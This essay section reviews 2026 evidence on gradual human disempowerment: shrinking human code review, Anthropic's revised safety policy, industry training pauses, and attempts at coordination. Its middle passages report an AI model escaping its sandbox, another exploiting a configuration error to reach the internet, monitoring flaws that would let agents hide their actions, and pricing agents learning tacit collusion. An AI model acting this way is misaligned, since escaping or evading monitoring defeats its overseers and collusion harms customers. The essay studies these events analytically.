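Kulveit and his critics argue mostly about the future, but some early steps of the argument are already visible. Companies are handing work to AI, developers are revising their safety promises, and governments have begun to discuss limits. This evidence comes from a world that still needs human labour, so we can learn little from it about the later steps.

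### Handing over decisions

A company can use AI without giving up control, so figures on how many companies use AI do not measure how much control they have given up. A lawyer who has a program draft a letter keeps control of its contents if she reads it before signing. She gives up some control if she signs it unread, and more if she can no longer write such a letter herself.

Software companies offer a better test because they record who checked what. A programmer submits a change as a *pull request*, and a colleague usually reviews it before it enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company came close in the tenth month, when it attributed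 about 90 per cent of the requests to AI.

The number of pull requests had by then grown 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Combining these shares with the growth in volume gives a rough picture of what happened to every 100 requests the company used to handle:

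| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two thirds more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person looked at rose ninefold. Human review grew while its share of the total shrank, which is relative disempowerment on a small scale.

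The company could still reverse this. To restore the old standard at the new volume, its staff would have to review about 30 per cent more requests and comment on nearly twice as many. That would be expensive, and more so with every further increase in output. In Critch's story of the automated chief executive, the board also gradually stops holding check-ins, but eventually it cannot resume them.

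He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. These measures miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. If the unreviewed changes were as good as the reviewed ones, the company's decision was sensible, and losing oversight need not harm the owners.

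The study also does not show whether competition caused the shift. The company had set its own target, and He and colleagues did not compare it with firms under less pressure. They describe it as an unusually favourable case for AI, with no limits on spending for the tools. Deciding the 2021 argument between Christiano and Critch would also require knowing how much output the company would have lost by keeping its old standard of review, which cannot be measured from one company that relaxed its standard.

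*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. About two thirds came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing, and projects approved changes from people with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. Many open-source projects sell nothing, so competition for customers is unlikely to be the main reason. A shortage of human attention is a simpler explanation. Raymond Douglas made a related objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a result of competition alone.

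The developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) also described a shortage of attention. They blamed the number and size of AI-assisted requests, pressure to produce, and authors who were careless with their own submissions. Some reviewers became tired and skimmed or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to review found it no easier to keep up. The software company StrongDM has gone further and instructs its AI agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans."

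Other evidence suggests that people remain careful when they do review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. It also cites evidence that many AI-written pull requests get no review, and that people often steer the AI agent instead of examining its code independently. Together, these studies show people checking a shrinking share of the work, but not that any organisation has lost the ability to check it.

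### A safety promise that depends on competitors

Competition plays a clearer part in AI developers' safety promises. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

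The company dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites "a collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

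Anthropic gives the same reasoning as Alder's managers in the two-firm game, although it had publicly promised to behave otherwise. Few pieces of evidence fit the idea of a race to the bottom as well. But Anthropic also says that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it changed its policy because of what it expected its rivals to do. A company that simply wants more freedom also has reason to blame its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered.

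Not every part of the policy became weaker. Anthropic now promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and to have outsiders review it in some cases. It also publishes one set of standards for itself and another that it recommends to the whole industry. For AI that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that every developer be able to protect its models even from well-resourced thieves. For its own models, it promises ambitious security research but says it cannot guarantee that level of protection alone.

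Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic is clearly ahead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can.

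The second promise resembles the verifiable deal that would let Alder and Birch both keep human review. Verification becomes harder with more firms. If Anthropic had five careful competitors and an independent 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would have such evidence about all five only about a third of the time. The promise would then usually not apply, even though every competitor deserved trust. A single careless competitor would also release Anthropic from it. The July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains these commitments.

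### The pauses of 2026

Developers nevertheless slowed down several times in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety. An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company tested it.

In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI tightened security and blocked internet access. Three weeks later, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One would have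 let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

Anthropic then postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had caused the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company was moving dozens of engineers from improving the models to safety work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. Smaller experiments continued, which would recover part of the lost time.

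These decisions are evidence against the strongest version of the race argument, that no company can stop alone, but weaker evidence against the moderate version, that no company can stop alone for long. OpenAI's September pause was over by 1 October, and Anthropic planned a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before it announced the delay, so a delay of a few weeks did not threaten its survival.

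OpenAI paused after its own systems misbehaved, and Critch expected companies to respond to that kind of danger. An escaped model has an identifiable owner, unlike harm that many companies cause together. Nothing in 2026 tested whether a company whose own systems worked well would pause because the industry as a whole was moving too fast, though Anthropic's delay came closest.

Anthropic's delay also shows that a company can drop a promise to pause and then pause anyway, so formal promises are an imperfect guide to what companies do. They matter most when keeping them would be very expensive, and a six-week delay may not have been expensive enough to test whether a company would pause without one.

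### Attempts to agree on a slower pace

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The number of signatures soon passed 1,200. According to the statement, the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but they did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*).

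Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, the standard name for the game between Alder and Birch. The signers know their own companies, so their belief that competition prevents a slowdown deserves weight. But they are predicting what would happen if one company slowed down, and the later pauses suggest that short slowdowns were possible.

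On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to coordinate a slower pace, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four paying AI subscribers sued the companies. They argued that an agreement between rivals to slow down breaks antitrust law and gives subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They did not object to any company slowing down by itself. Critch had named antitrust law as an obstacle in 2021. The lawsuit does not show that the agreement was illegal, but the risk of being sued may be enough to make companies cautious. Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between companies on slowing down, or at least to make them possible.

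The companies signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September, promising to police themselves. On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), his suggestions included independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government could have the power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and warned that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control". By then, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

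David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture because large companies can absorb the fixed costs and small ones cannot. If audits hypothetically cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on them, while a company with $100 million would spend half. Exempting small companies would solve this, but some safety advocates worry especially about small models that anyone can download and modify. The objection concerns who would pay for the rules and does not show that companies would slow down without them.

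The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence", with a first meeting due by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

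Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency gave a less specific account, saying Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Disputes over advanced chips also continued (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

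The military agreement would forbid the automatic retaliation in one version of Critch's Flash War story, but it would not prevent the other version, in which people give the order themselves because of a false alarm. The new channel for reporting incidents might help more, since a government that discovers a malfunction could warn the other before it responds. Neither measure lets one government check how the other's weapons work.

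In 2021 Shulman expected a few great powers to cooperate once they understood the danger, while Critch feared they would race. In 2026, as Shulman assumed, only a few companies and two governments had to talk, and they were doing so within months. But as Critch would have predicted, the companies' leaders asked for binding limits and did not get them, and both governments kept competing.

Shulman's prediction also assumed that truthful AI advisers would warn leaders of imminent death, but the warnings of 2026 came from executives whose companies had something to gain from the rules. Less than three months passed between Amodei's first essay and his second, compared with the 14 years that led to the Montreal Protocol. A limit that required a leading company or country to give up something it wants, and that its rivals could verify, would be better evidence for Shulman's prediction. As of early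 December 2026, neither government had accepted such a limit.

### AI agents that serve different users

The pauses and summits show how people behave when AI systems compete on their behalf, but not how the systems behave towards one another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that developers test their systems in isolation although the systems will soon interact. They also make the main point of Critch's case, that giving each person an aligned agent is not enough to prevent conflict if people's interests diverge.

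Hammond and colleagues list seven factors that can cause miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Three come from the agents' situation: private information, the difficulty of making believable promises, and networks in which a small change spreads widely. A fourth is selection pressure, where the way agents are trained and chosen favours bad behaviour, for example when competition removes cautious companies. The other three are feedback between systems that adapt to each other, new abilities or goals that appear only in a group, and new security weaknesses. Researchers can use the list to decide what to look for, but it doesn't estimate how often any of these problems will occur.

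Pricing experiments show how programs that serve their owners can harm customers. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues had simple learning programs compete on price in a simulated market. The programs regularly learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating or being told to collude. When one program cut its price, the others punished it with low prices for a while, and then prices gradually rose again. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on large language models also set high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices were.

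This process is close to a RAAP. The punishment works as a control loop that returns prices to their old level after a disturbance. Each program served its own firm well, while customers paid higher prices. But the process depended partly on the agents' instructions, at least in the second experiment, so it was not fully agent-agnostic. The experiments also complicate the idea that cooperation between AI systems would solve the problem of dangerous competition. Programs that could keep an agreement might let Alder and Birch preserve human review, but the same ability would let them overcharge borrowers.

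Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, also in 2024, tested for the opposite failure by having five language-model agents fish in a shared simulated lake that held up to 100 tonnes of fish. The fish left after each month's catch doubled, up to that limit, so the agents could take ten tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each took twelve, 40 tonnes would remain after the first month and grow to 80, then 20 would remain and grow to 40, and the third month's catch would empty the lake.

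All but the most capable models failed to keep the fish alive for the full year, and even the best managed it in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when they first considered what would happen if everyone acted as they did. More capable models also did better, so part of the failure came from poor planning, which further progress may correct. But in the game between Alder and Birch, each firm drops review because it has planned correctly, and cleverer managers would do the same. The models tested also date from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about systems released two years later.

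Laboratory agents usually lack some of the features that Critch's stories depend on. They often run on copies of one model, their users are imaginary, and nobody goes bankrupt. A stronger experiment would pair agents from several developers with users who have real money at stake and can replace agents that lose.

Large groups of agents at a single company are a different case. When OpenAI tested its security in the autumn of 2026, it set teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws. This shows what groups of agents can do, but OpenAI was the only principal, an arrangement Critch and Krueger call single/multi delegation. The company could stop every agent by pausing its own work, as it had just done in September. If the agents had belonged to twenty companies in six countries, nobody could have ordered such a pause.

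### Measuring lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues asked for measures of how much influence people are losing. The oldest candidate is labour's share of income. In the earlier example based on Korinek and Suh's model, this share had already fallen by about a third when wages peaked, so it could provide a warning while workers were still becoming better off.

Labour's share of income has two weaknesses as a measure of human influence. It can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as growing monopoly power or higher rents. It also counts only income, which is just one source of influence. If capital ownership were widely spread, labour's share could collapse without making most people poorer. Citizens could also lose influence while wages stayed high if a government used AI to police them.

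Employment among young people in jobs that AI can do may change sooner. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff before they replace anyone else, so a fall among young workers would fit their account. But companies also hire fewer beginners when interest rates rise or when they have recently hired too many people. Researchers can partly separate these causes by comparing young and older workers in the same occupation and company. Even a clear effect of AI would show only that employers need fewer beginners, not that young people had less influence over the state or that companies would later replace senior staff.

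Another approach is to study how people use AI assistants. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic at the time, and their co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. The four researchers looked for conversations that might distort a person's picture of reality, replace their moral judgement, or lead them to act against their values. In one pattern, people repeatedly asked the assistant what to write to a romantic partner and seemed to send its messages word for word.

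Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of over 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. If each had one conversation a week and the same rate applied, up to about 800,000 conversations a week would carry that risk. The real number could be much lower or higher, because people may use ChatGPT differently from Claude, and many have more than one conversation a week.

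The share of moderate or severe cases rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This comparison used conversations that people chose to rate, so the rise might reflect a change in who left ratings or in how much they trusted AI. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

They also found that people rated these conversations higher than average. Developers use such ratings in training, so a company that optimises for them could encourage dependence without meaning to. Tom Davidson's scenario, in which customers choose flattering assistants and companies sell them, relies on the same preference. The ratings show that many people like such answers when they get them, but not that customers would leave a company that refused to give them. Some people later regretted sending messages the assistant had written, and said the words had not been their own.

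The study measures something different from the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues predict. A person who defers to an assistant in her love life can still have influence by voting, striking and owning shares, while someone who thinks for herself can lose influence if nobody needs her work. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI systems. If members of those teams defer too much to their assistants, and the teams win because they are faster, more and more important work may reflect values that nobody on the teams holds.

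Code review records could help to test this, because they show what people examined as well as what they used. Researchers could collect similar records for loans, medical decisions and new laws, then track the share of decisions in each field that a person examined before they took effect and how often that person changed the result. If the share examined fell, people would be checking less. If reviewers almost never changed the result, they might be inattentive, or the system might usually be right. Researchers could tell these apart by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.
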